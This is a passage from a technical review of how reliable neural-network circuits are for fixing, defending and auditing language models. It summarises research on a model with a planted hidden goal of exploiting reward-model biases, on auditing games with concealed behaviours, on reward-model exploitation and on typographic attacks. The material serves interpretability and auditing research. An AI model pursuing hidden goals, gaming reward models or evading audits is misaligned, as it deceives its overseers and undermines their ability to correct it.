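R₁ is still 0.5 when the rankings are completely unrelated, and R₂ is higher for larger effects, regardless of side effects. The standard deviation of the outcome over repeated searches is probably more useful on its own than the index.

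Seth and colleagues have not yet measured this variation at scale, and their own experiments on editing and compressing models use a single seed. They make the same criticism of the circuit-restricted refusal edits, which three of them also worked on. In six models from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, EAP-IG's component circuits for IOI and Greater-Than had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds. Edits based on such similar circuits might well have similar effects, but a small difference could matter if it includes a component that many other tasks use.

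## Does a robustness fix based on a circuit hold on new inputs?

A robustness fix is a change meant to keep a model's behaviour correct when its inputs shift or someone manipulates them. If a circuit shows that a model relies on a spurious cue, one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it, an engineer can cut the pathway that carries the cue. The fix then has to work on inputs the engineer never saw.

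### Cutting the features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known fix of this kind, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They tested it on a classifier that predicts from a short professional biography whether a person is a professor or a nurse. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could not learn from that data to ignore gender.

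Their circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features, because a single head or neuron often does several unrelated things and is hard to label. An autoencoder rewrites an activation vector *x* as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where *vᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ* is how strongly the feature is active, *b* is a constant and *ε* is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. SHIFT then works as follows:

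1. Train the classifier, here a simple one on top of Pythia-70M, on the biased data.
2. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error, and keep the features with the largest effects. This needs no corrupted prompts. In the biography task it left 67 features.
3. Look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
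4. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the features still switched off.

The test data contained men and women in both professions. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession that the classifier classifies least accurately.

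| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fix | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Automatic choice of neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Automatic choice of features | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used such data. The two automatic methods used balanced data to find the neurons or features with the most influence on gender accuracy, but did worse than SHIFT on the worst group.

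Women professors and male nurses were new to the classifier, so they do test the fix on shifted inputs. But their biographies came from the same collection as the training data, and any reader would recognise gender as a cue. A person might miss a subtler cue, and nobody can interpret a cue in the error term *ε*, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. The comparison also lacks a control that switches off 55 features at random.

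In SHIFT, the circuit gives a person a short list of features to read. An unstable circuit does less harm here than in other uses, provided its errors make the list too long rather than too short. An extra feature adds some reading time, but if the circuit misses a gender feature, the classifier can go on using it.

### Later runs of SHIFT

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reran SHIFT on the biographies in three language models as a baseline for its own method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso's profession accuracy was about as high as SHIFT's or slightly higher, and its worst-group accuracy matched or beat that of the best method without access to balanced data. Since a different way of selecting features worked about as well, the fix probably doesn't depend on finding one particular circuit.

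Other researchers have turned SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with an automatic rule, and *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same approach on the biographies and on Amazon reviews. Both score an autoencoder by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

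Applied to the profession accuracies in the table, the formula gives SHIFT without retraining (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also does not use a human judge. It reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy from autoencoders trained to capture rare concepts, but it uses balanced data to choose which features to remove. This loses SHIFT's main advantage, which is that it doesn't need balanced data. Anyone who has such data could simply train on it.

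None of these results contradicts the original one, but they provide little evidence about whether the fix would still work on text from a different source, such as job applications instead of online biographies.

### Stopping written words from fooling an image model

Żukowska and colleagues tried a circuit-based defence against typographic attacks on OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. In such an attack, someone writes a word like "orange" on a picture of something else, and the model classifies the picture as an orange.

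They searched for a circuit with the attacked images as the clean input and the same images without text as the corrupted input. The circuit should then contain the route through which the written word affects the answer. For each component in it, they calculated a direction *v*, the average difference between its activations with and without the text. When the model runs, the defence removes the part of each activation *h* that points in that direction:

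h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v

Here *c* measures how far *h* points along *v*, and α sets the strength.

With large text, the attack succeeded on 39.1% of images before the defence and 2.8% after it. Żukowska and colleagues chose the value of α that cuts the success rate by about 90%, so the defence's effect on accuracy is more informative. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and accuracy on attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. When the text ran along the border of the image, accuracy on ordinary images fell more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

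Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit did not have this effect, so the defence depends on which edges are steered. However, Żukowska and colleagues tested the defence on the same 13 attack words they used to build it, and an attacker can write any word. They also didn't compare it with fine-tuning the model on attacked images.

A second experiment used circuits for recognising assault rifles, revolvers and rifles in a different task, finding images that match a caption. The attack inserts danger-related words into captions. The rate at which the model retrieved manipulated items fell from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, depending on the circuit, and ordinary retrieval stayed about as good. This is better evidence of generalisation, because the circuits came from a different task. But the published comparison is only with the unsteered model, so steering random edges might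 have helped too.

### Inputs on which a circuit stops matching the model

If a circuit leaves out parts of the model that matter on some inputs, a fix that changes only the circuit can fail on those inputs. Average faithfulness can hide this problem, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three hand-drawn circuits matched the model worst (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*). For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs on all million pairs.

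| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 1 in 170, and a divergence of 14.64 would mean a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million.

The IOI prompts on which the circuit did worst often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary sentences and become active in romantic ones. Their prompts used only eight different objects, so other objects could give worse results. On the Docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, and its parameter "file" showed up in the circuit's answer. The Greater-Than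 circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

The test is harsher than earlier tests of IOI because it pairs each prompt with corrupted prompts about other places and objects, while the earlier tests changed only the names. This probably raises the averages, but it doesn't explain why results are worse for romantic objects than for other objects, which is more worrying for anyone planning a fix.

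Rare failures matter most when something is searching for them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of an engineer who edits a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during training. The model being trained could find and exploit inputs where the edit fails.

Circuits also tend not to reproduce the model's mistakes, which are what a robustness fix is supposed to repair. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with activations outside the circuit replaced by their averages, the tested circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. An engineer who isolates one of these circuits to study an error will usually find that the circuit doesn't reproduce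 it.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the hand-drawn IOI circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of those errors, compared with 14.2% for the original circuit, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions did worse. A natural next step would be to change those heads in the full model and test whether the errors disappear on unfamiliar templates.

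Part of the gap exists because the model's wrong answers often win by a small margin, so a small disturbance can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that won by the same margin, the gap shrank or disappeared in several multiple-choice tasks, but it remained in all the IOI circuits.

Despite these gaps, a circuit can help predict where a model will fail. Wang and colleagues used the IOI circuit to design prompts that confuse GPT-2 small. The circuit steers the model away from a repeated name, so repeating the correct name as well makes the model more likely to choose the wrong one. They caution that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand why the prompts work.

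### Steering on templates nobody has tried

Because circuits differ between templates, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably predict how changing a circuit will affect an unseen template. They accept that such changes have improved benchmark scores, but a benchmark covers only some of the ways people might phrase a task.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which patching meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular ones. They took the two subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small whose circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.126 and tested each prompt's circuit on the other prompt. The score is the probability of the verb form that the prompt calls for, minus the probability of the other form.

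| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The transfer worked fairly well in one direction and failed badly in the other, where the model came to prefer the wrong form.

This case is weaker evidence than it seems because the edges outside the circuit carry activations from the corrupted prompt ("The teachers the parents"), which calls for the opposite verb form. Even a circuit that did nothing would therefore leave the model with a negative score. Wu and colleagues don't report the score for the corrupted prompt, so −0.224 could mean that the circuit pushed the model the wrong way or that it had no effect. Their description also seems to swap the two verb forms, since "The teachers the parent" needs a singular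 verb, as in "the parent likes".

Either way, the circuit didn't transfer. But this result is from one pair of prompts, and each circuit came from a single prompt. An engineer would normally use many prompts in many templates, which might give a circuit that transfers better. Wu and colleagues suggest that an engineer can be more confident in the effect of a change when the circuits for different templates are more alike.

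### Can a consistent circuit predict generalisation?

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a related way to assess models. A model that solves every version of a task with the same circuit has probably learned a general method, while one whose circuit changes from version to version will probably fail on some of them.

Sun gives each edge *e* a score instead of deciding whether it is in or out of the circuit:

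c(e) = average of [loss with e ablated − loss of the full model]

The scores for all edges form a "soft circuit", which avoids the problem of choosing a threshold. Sun splits a task into subtasks, computes a soft circuit for each, and compares them by Spearman correlation. A model is stable on the task if the average correlation between subtasks is above a chosen level, however the task is split among the ways under consideration. (This differs from the stability that bootstrap tests measure, which concerns new samples of the same kind of prompt.)

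The main example is addition in Gemma 2 2B. Sun made 64 subtasks by varying the number of digits in each of the two numbers from one to eight. At a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the soft circuits fell into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from problems with a longer second number. A model that had fully learned that a + b equals b + a should treat these two kinds alike, but swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, measured on 1,000 problems per subtask.

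Sun describes this as a correlation that may point to a causal link. But poor accuracy could itself make the soft circuits differ, because when a model can't do a subtask, its loss may depend on many unrelated edges.

A model can use a circuit consistently and still give wrong answers. The biography classifier could have used the same gender features for every biography in its training data and still failed on women professors. Circuit consistency is therefore informative only if the subtasks include cases where a spurious cue leads to the wrong answer. Sun also reports results for Boolean expressions and sports questions, and finds that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more consistent.

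### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a circuit-based fix would use unseen templates and compare the fix with both a random control of equal size and ordinary fine-tuning. No published robustness fix seems to have been tested in all three ways.

**Unseen templates.** To test a fix, engineers should hold back whole templates, not just some of the prompts made from each. Many templates can share a circuit, so the held-back ones should include some whose circuits differ clearly from those used to design the fix. For free text such as biographies, the test data should come from a different source. Certified circuits stay the same under small changes to the discovery data, but a new template can be a large change, so these tests are still needed.

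A random control should match the fix in size and kind. For SHIFT, this would mean switching off 55 randomly chosen features that are active on the biographies, then retraining as before. If that also improved accuracy on the worst group, some of the benefit would come from the retraining rather than the choice of features.

The fairest comparison for SHIFT is a classifier fine-tuned on a small number of balanced examples. Training on the full balanced data did slightly better than SHIFT, so the practical question is how many labelled women professors and male nurses fine-tuning needs to match the result of one person reading 67 features. If 20 are enough, most developers would be better off collecting the examples. SHIFT would still be useful when such examples don't exist or when nobody knows in advance which cue is the problem.

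The test should also report a high percentile of the error as well as the average. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts this takes. With 1,282 independently drawn prompts, an engineer can be 95% confident that the error on at least 95% of all such prompts is no higher than the 96th percentile of the measured errors. A similar guarantee for all but the worst 0.1% of prompts takes about 31,000 prompts at 99.9% confidence. Both guarantees hold only for prompts of the kind sampled, so a fix that passes on 15 templates could still fail on a new one.

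## Can an audit of a model rest on a circuit?

An engineer repairing a model has to find one harmful pathway, but an auditor may have to show that none exists. Some auditors check whether a model relies on something it should not, such as an applicant's sex in a loan decision, while others check whether its developer is right that it lacks a certain behaviour.

An auditor needs to find only one pathway to show that a model uses an applicant's sex. If suppressing a feature that represents the applicant's sex changes the decision, the model used that feature on that application. To show that the model doesn't use the applicant's sex, the auditor has to rule out every pathway on every relevant application. A faithful circuit can't do this, because the rest of the model may produce or alter the same behaviour in another way. Several circuits can also pass the same tests, as Méloux and colleagues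 stress, so a head's absence from one of them is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### How a faithful circuit can clear a biased model

Suppose a lender uses a language model that approves a loan when its score is above zero. The score depends mostly on the applicant's finances, but the model also adds 0.3 for men and subtracts 0.3 for women. Attention head A infers the applicant's sex from the first name and passes it on. Head B does the same, but only when head A's signal is missing, similar to the backup name movers in GPT-2 small.

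The auditor knows from an earlier study that head A reads the applicant's sex, and wants to know whether the loan decision depends on it. To find the circuit, the auditor replaces each component's output with its average over many applications and measures how much the score changes. Replacing head A's output doesn't change the score because head B supplies the missing signal, so head A seems irrelevant. Replacing head B's output doesn't change the score either, because head B is inactive in the intact model. The circuit therefore contains only the parts that process the applicant's finances.

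The auditor then tests the circuit by keeping it intact and replacing everything else with averages:

| Applicant | Full model | Circuit alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Man, strong finances | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Woman, strong finances | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Man, borderline finances | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Woman, borderline finances | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The average score is 1.1 in both columns because the circuit's errors for men and women cancel out, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1. The circuit also makes the same decision as the model for three of the four applicants, but not for the woman with borderline finances, whom the model refuses because of her sex. An auditor who looks only at the averages would clear the model.

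Switching off head A in the full model wouldn't reveal the problem, because head B would preserve the gap between men and women. The auditor would have to switch off both heads at once. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 487,000 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

It would help here to remove the circuit and test what remains, as in the independence test of Shi and colleagues. Without the financial circuit, the loan model's score would still differ between men and women. The simplest test doesn't need a circuit. The auditor changes the name on the borderline application from "Mary" to "John", and the refusal becomes an approval.

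### How attribution graphs work

A circuit made of heads and MLP blocks doesn't show what information those parts carry. Attribution graphs are meant to show this by using features that people can label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in 2024. This matters here because most other evidence about circuits comes from much smaller models.

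The method has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP blocks in that layer and all later ones. The training penalizes inaccurate imitation and rewards using few features at a time. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.
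2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. This gives the replacement model, the stand-in that researchers study instead of the original.
3. For the prompt under study, add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real MLP block. Also fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values they have in the real model.
4. Draw a graph of the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight A = a · w, where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt.
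5. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the direct effects between features linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 1.5 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.3 from a "state" feature and 0.6 from an error term. The total is 2.4, and a quarter of it is unexplained. An auditor can't trace that quarter back further because error terms have no incoming edges.

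With the error terms, the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. The error terms are set to whatever values make the outputs match, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. Without them, the stand-in built from the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions didn't inflate the figure. Reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model's transcoder and 21.7% for Haiku's.

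Even if the stand-in gives the same answer as the model on one prompt, it may compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change inside both models. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the real model. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step. The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the path through "Texas" isn't the model's only route to the answer.

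### What a graph can miss

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a free version of the tools for models with public weights, also says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

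Some of the gaps would matter a great deal in an audit:

- **Attention.** The graph shows what information a head moves, but not why the head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. If an applicant's sex changed which part of a loan application a head attends to, a graph could miss it in the same way.
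- **Unfamiliar text.** On a prompt with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms. The transcoder probably imitates the model worst on text unlike its training data, and unusual inputs are often the ones an auditor worries about.
- **Inactive features.** A graph shows only active features, but the model's answer may depend on one that is switched off. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". To explain why the model invented an answer, an auditor would have to know what kept the "can't answer" features off.
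- **Other prompts.** Each graph describes one prompt, and comparing graphs is difficult because the transcoder often splits one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Pruning can also remove the pathway an auditor is looking for. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues show that the default threshold left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236. Parekh found that different prunings of one graph can give quite different circuits, so an auditor who reports that a feature is missing should at least check looser thresholds.

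### A hidden goal with a path around it

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had planted the goal of getting high scores from reward models. That team first trained the model on text about a fictional study of reward models' biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

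Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature for these biases was active on all 100 short prompts written as a conversation between a person and an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without that format. This suggests that training had tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant, so the goal was present even when the conversation had nothing to do with the biases.

Suppressing this and related features changed the model's behaviour. One bias was to follow a poem with a verse about the poem itself, and suppression cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model added advice to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and advice to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

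The chocolate example is closer to the invented loan case. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The hidden-goal features contributed only weakly to this answer. Several stronger pathways ran from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, to "chocolate" without involving the hidden goal. Lindsey and colleagues think training had given the model a habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the topic was food. An auditor who found the hidden-goal pathway and stopped there would have missed most of the explanation.

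The hidden-goal features still mattered, because pushing them to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables". But that is a stronger intervention than removing them, so it doesn't show that removing them alone would stop the model from recommending chocolate.

This case also doesn't show that attribution graphs would reveal an unknown goal, because the researchers already knew the model's goal and trained the transcoder on data that included the documents describing the biases. If their method found no problem in a model, they would count that as only "a very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

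Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and that the method detects such a goal a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability becomes

0.10 × 0.75 / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.077

A clean result lowers the risk of a dangerous goal only from 10% to 7.7%. If the method detected 95% of such goals, the risk would fall to about 0.6%. The 25% detection rate behind the 7.7% figure is made up, since giving insight on a quarter of prompts is not the same as finding a quarter of dangerous goals. Nobody can say how much a clean result should reassure people until someone measures how often the method misses a real problem.

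### Auditing a model that has changed

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, so an auditor may want to reuse one after the developer updates the model. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Friedman and Song look for the features behind a fact by editing that fact in the model and comparing the attribution graphs from before and after the edit. For example, they used MEMIT to make Gemma-2-2B place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, then built both graphs with the transcoder that other researchers had trained on the original model.

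The researchers rank features by multiplying the change in each feature's activation by the change in its influence on the answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the features that disappeared included some that respond to text about the Louvre and the French Revolution, and the new ones included features for Roman antiquity and the papacy. The labels come from example texts published with the transcoder, so the researchers didn't write them to suit the result.

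But most changes in the graph can't be about the edited fact. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the feature nodes in the edited model's graph counted as newly active. Friedman and Song measured how much activations change on prompts about unedited facts and kept only the nodes with larger changes, which left 14.0% of the nodes. Even then, some features seem to be side effects of MEMIT, since one of the top-ranked features for the Eiffel Tower edit was also among the top features for 11 other edits.

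The edit also made the transcoder less accurate. Friedman and Song use two scores from Ameisen and colleagues. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score measures how much of the output the graph traces back to the prompt without passing through an error term. If an answer depends on a chain of three steps that each get 80% of their input from features and tokens, completeness is 0.8 but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

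After one edit, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, but completeness by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. The transcoder therefore became unreliable where the model had changed, and an auditor who checked only completeness, or only unrelated prompts, would have seen little sign of this. With ten edits, the replacement score on edited prompts fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36. Friedman and Song also tried retraining the transcoder on Wikipedia text from the edited model. Training stopped almost immediately because one edit barely affects performance on general text. The replacement score did not recover.

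They tested the selected features by changing the top 5% together in the original model, across 24 edits. The table shows how far this moved the score of the new or old answer (its logit minus the average logit of all tokens). For comparison, they changed the same number of features chosen only by their influence on the answer.

| Aim | Filter | Circuit-Diff | Ranking by influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
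| Raise the new answer | No | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer | Yes | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | No | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | Yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was better than the plain ranking at finding features that produce the new answer. For the old answer, the plain ranking did about as well without the filter and better with it. An auditor who wants to know where a model gets an existing answer would therefore gain little from editing the model and comparing graphs. Circuit-Diff is more useful for checking what an edit added.

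Friedman and Song warn that a wrong localization can still be convincing, because a ranked list of features with readable examples looks like an identified circuit. They advise verifying such results independently before using them to make claims about what a deployed model does or doesn't know.

### Internal evidence in published audits

Researchers test auditing tools with auditing games, in which someone fine-tunes a model to have a hidden behaviour and an auditor tries to uncover it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual measure of success as uplift, the improvement a tool gives to an auditing agent. Suppose an agent uncovers the hidden behaviour in 11 of 20 models by questioning them, and in 13 when it can also inspect circuits. The uplift is two models, no matter how many convincing circuits the agent produced.

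Most of the internal evidence in these games comes from activations and single features rather than circuits. In the tests that *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses, for example, auditing agents can choose from five tools that look inside the model and five that don't. The internal tools include sparse autoencoders, activation steering and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into a guess at the next word. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It beat all the other interpretability tools at uncovering what a model was keeping secret. That result compares only interpretability tools, so it doesn't show whether they work better than questioning the model.

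*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) plants three objectives in a Mistral model and a Qwen model, including one to promote an invented dessert brand and one to argue for the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles. The auditing method approximates the altered model's activations using features from a set of reference models, subtracts the approximation from the real activations, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the remainder. The planted objective should appear in the remainder because the reference models don't have it. The method thus looks for changes that existing features can't describe, which Circuit-Diff had trouble with.

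The resulting features were 5.2 to 21.8 times as active on prompts that elicited the planted objective as on control prompts. Suppressing them reduced the rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to 0% and left the rate on control prompts at 0%. This is strong evidence that the features drive the behaviour, and it doesn't require a circuit. But the models showed the behaviour on every eliciting prompt, so a person reading the answers would have noticed it too. The experiment shows that an auditor can explain and switch off a behaviour that is visible on known prompts, but finding a behaviour when nobody knows which prompts to try is harder.

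Planted behaviours may also differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* notes that the results of auditing games can vary considerably with how researchers trained the target model, and that a tool's benefit in these games may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. The same caution probably applies to *AuditBench* (2026), which also tests auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

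### Circuits as a source of hypotheses

The best argument for using circuits in audits is that they can suggest what to test. Behavioural tests work well when the auditor knows which part of the input to change. In the loan example, swapping the applicant's name was enough. But a model might also infer an applicant's sex from a women's college or maternity leave, and an auditor might not think of every such cue. If an attribution graph for a refused application contains a path from the college's name to the refusal, the auditor can write pairs of applications that differ only in the college and count how often the decision changes.

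The conclusion then rests on those pairs, so a wrong suggestion wastes only some time, as with SHIFT. Lindsey and colleagues report that when their method works, a trained person can often spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it can take longer. They expect finding the right hypothesis to be the hardest part of explaining more capable models, and say that several of the mechanisms in Haiku surprised them.

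Whether circuits are worth this effort depends on what an auditor could find with less work. An auditor could ask another language model to list cues that might reveal an applicant's sex, or read the most influential features without tracing the connections between them. In Circuit-Diff's results for the old answer, a simple ranking matched a more elaborate method. An auditing game would measure the difference directly if one group had circuits, another had only a ranked list of features and a third had only the model's answers.

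Behavioural tests can also put a statistical bound on a negative claim, which circuits can't yet do. If an auditor tests 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of applications and the decision never changes within a pair, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would change in fewer than 0.3% of such pairs. Like the sample-size guarantees for robustness fixes, this bound covers only the kind of pair tested, but a graph can suggest other kinds to try.

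## Does agreement between runs or methods make a circuit more reliable?

Méloux and colleagues found that a small change in the data or settings can produce a very different circuit. Several researchers therefore recommend running the search more than once and building a consensus circuit from only the edges that appear in all or most runs.

What agreement shows depends on what changed between the runs. An edge that recurs across different samples of prompts is probably not a product of sampling noise, while one that recurs across different thresholds just scores well above the cut-off. Neither kind of repetition can expose a systematic error in the method, such as EAP-IG's tendency to give inaccurate scores to edges whose activations change unevenly between the two prompts. That requires a different method that doesn't share the error.

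### How much agreement can filter out

Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 edges in a graph of 10,000, and each discovery method finds 80% of these true edges but also keeps 5% of the 9,900 false ones. A single method then returns 80 true edges and 495 false ones, so its precision (the share of returned edges that are true) is about 14%.

If three methods make errors independently and each keeps 5% of false edges, the chance that all three keep a given false edge is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Only one or two false edges survive, so 98% of the edges in the intersection are real. But if each method keeps 80% of true edges, all three keep only 0.8³, or 51%, so the intersection loses almost half of the real circuit.

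Now suppose that 99 of each method's 495 false edges are common to all three, and the remaining errors are still independent. The intersection then includes all 99, and its precision falls to about 34%.

| Rule | True edges kept | False edges kept (independent errors) | Precision | False edges kept (99 shared) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One method | 80 | 495 | 14% | 495 | 14% |
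| All three methods | 51 | 1 | 98% | 100 | 34% |
| At least two of three | 90 | 72 | 56% | 146 | 38% |
| Any of the three | 99 | 1,412 | 7% | 1,240 | 7% |

Shared errors also make the methods look more consistent. In this example, two methods have a Jaccard index of 0.08 if their errors are independent and 0.18 if they share the 99 false edges. Methods can therefore agree more even when their consensus is less accurate.

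In practice, circuit discovery methods are far from independent. EAP and EAP-IG both rely on gradients, and methods that use the same corrupted prompt all miss the edges that prompt fails to reveal. Voting cannot recover an edge that every method misses.

Redundancy in the model causes a different problem. If either of two interchangeable paths is enough (an OR gate), and each of three runs keeps one of them at random, all three runs keep the same path only one time in four. The other three times, strict consensus keeps neither path, and the circuit fails even though each run's circuit worked. With ten such pairs, strict consensus has about a one in a million chance of keeping a path from every pair. A majority vote of the three runs always keeps exactly one path from each pair.

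The best rule also depends on the use. An editor needs precision to avoid changing weights unnecessarily. An auditor looking for every route by which a model could use an applicant's sex would do better to start from every edge that at least one method found, even though most of them will be false.

### Keeping edges whose sign is consistent

The simplest way to form a consensus is to repeat the search on new samples of prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* for an entry in the MIB benchmark's circuit-finding competition. They computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples and found that 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on IOI scored positive in some samples and negative in others. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions, the figure was 6.5%. Both figures exclude edges whose average score was practically zero. An edge whose sign changes seems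 to help the right answer in one sample and hurt it in another.

Their filter draws *R* bootstrap resamples of the prompts, scores every edge on each, and computes the interval

μ ± 1.96 · σ / √R

where μ is the edge's average score over the resamples and σ the standard deviation. It keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies on one side of a cut-off.

This filter is more lenient than it appears. The standard deviation across bootstrap resamples already estimates how much an edge's average score would change with a new dataset, so dividing it by √R makes the interval too narrow. For an edge with μ = 1 and σ = 1 and a cut-off of zero, the interval without the division runs from −0.96 to 2.96, so the edge's sign is uncertain. With the division and 10 resamples, it runs from 0.38 to 1.62, and the edge passes. With 1,000 resamples, almost every edge would pass, however noisy its score.

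Nikankin and colleagues measured the effect with MIB's two scores, both based on a plot of faithfulness against circuit size. The performance score is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly, even if they favour it more than the full model does. The distance score is the area between the curve and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave more like the model. The table shows the results on validation data, with the usual greedy edge selection.

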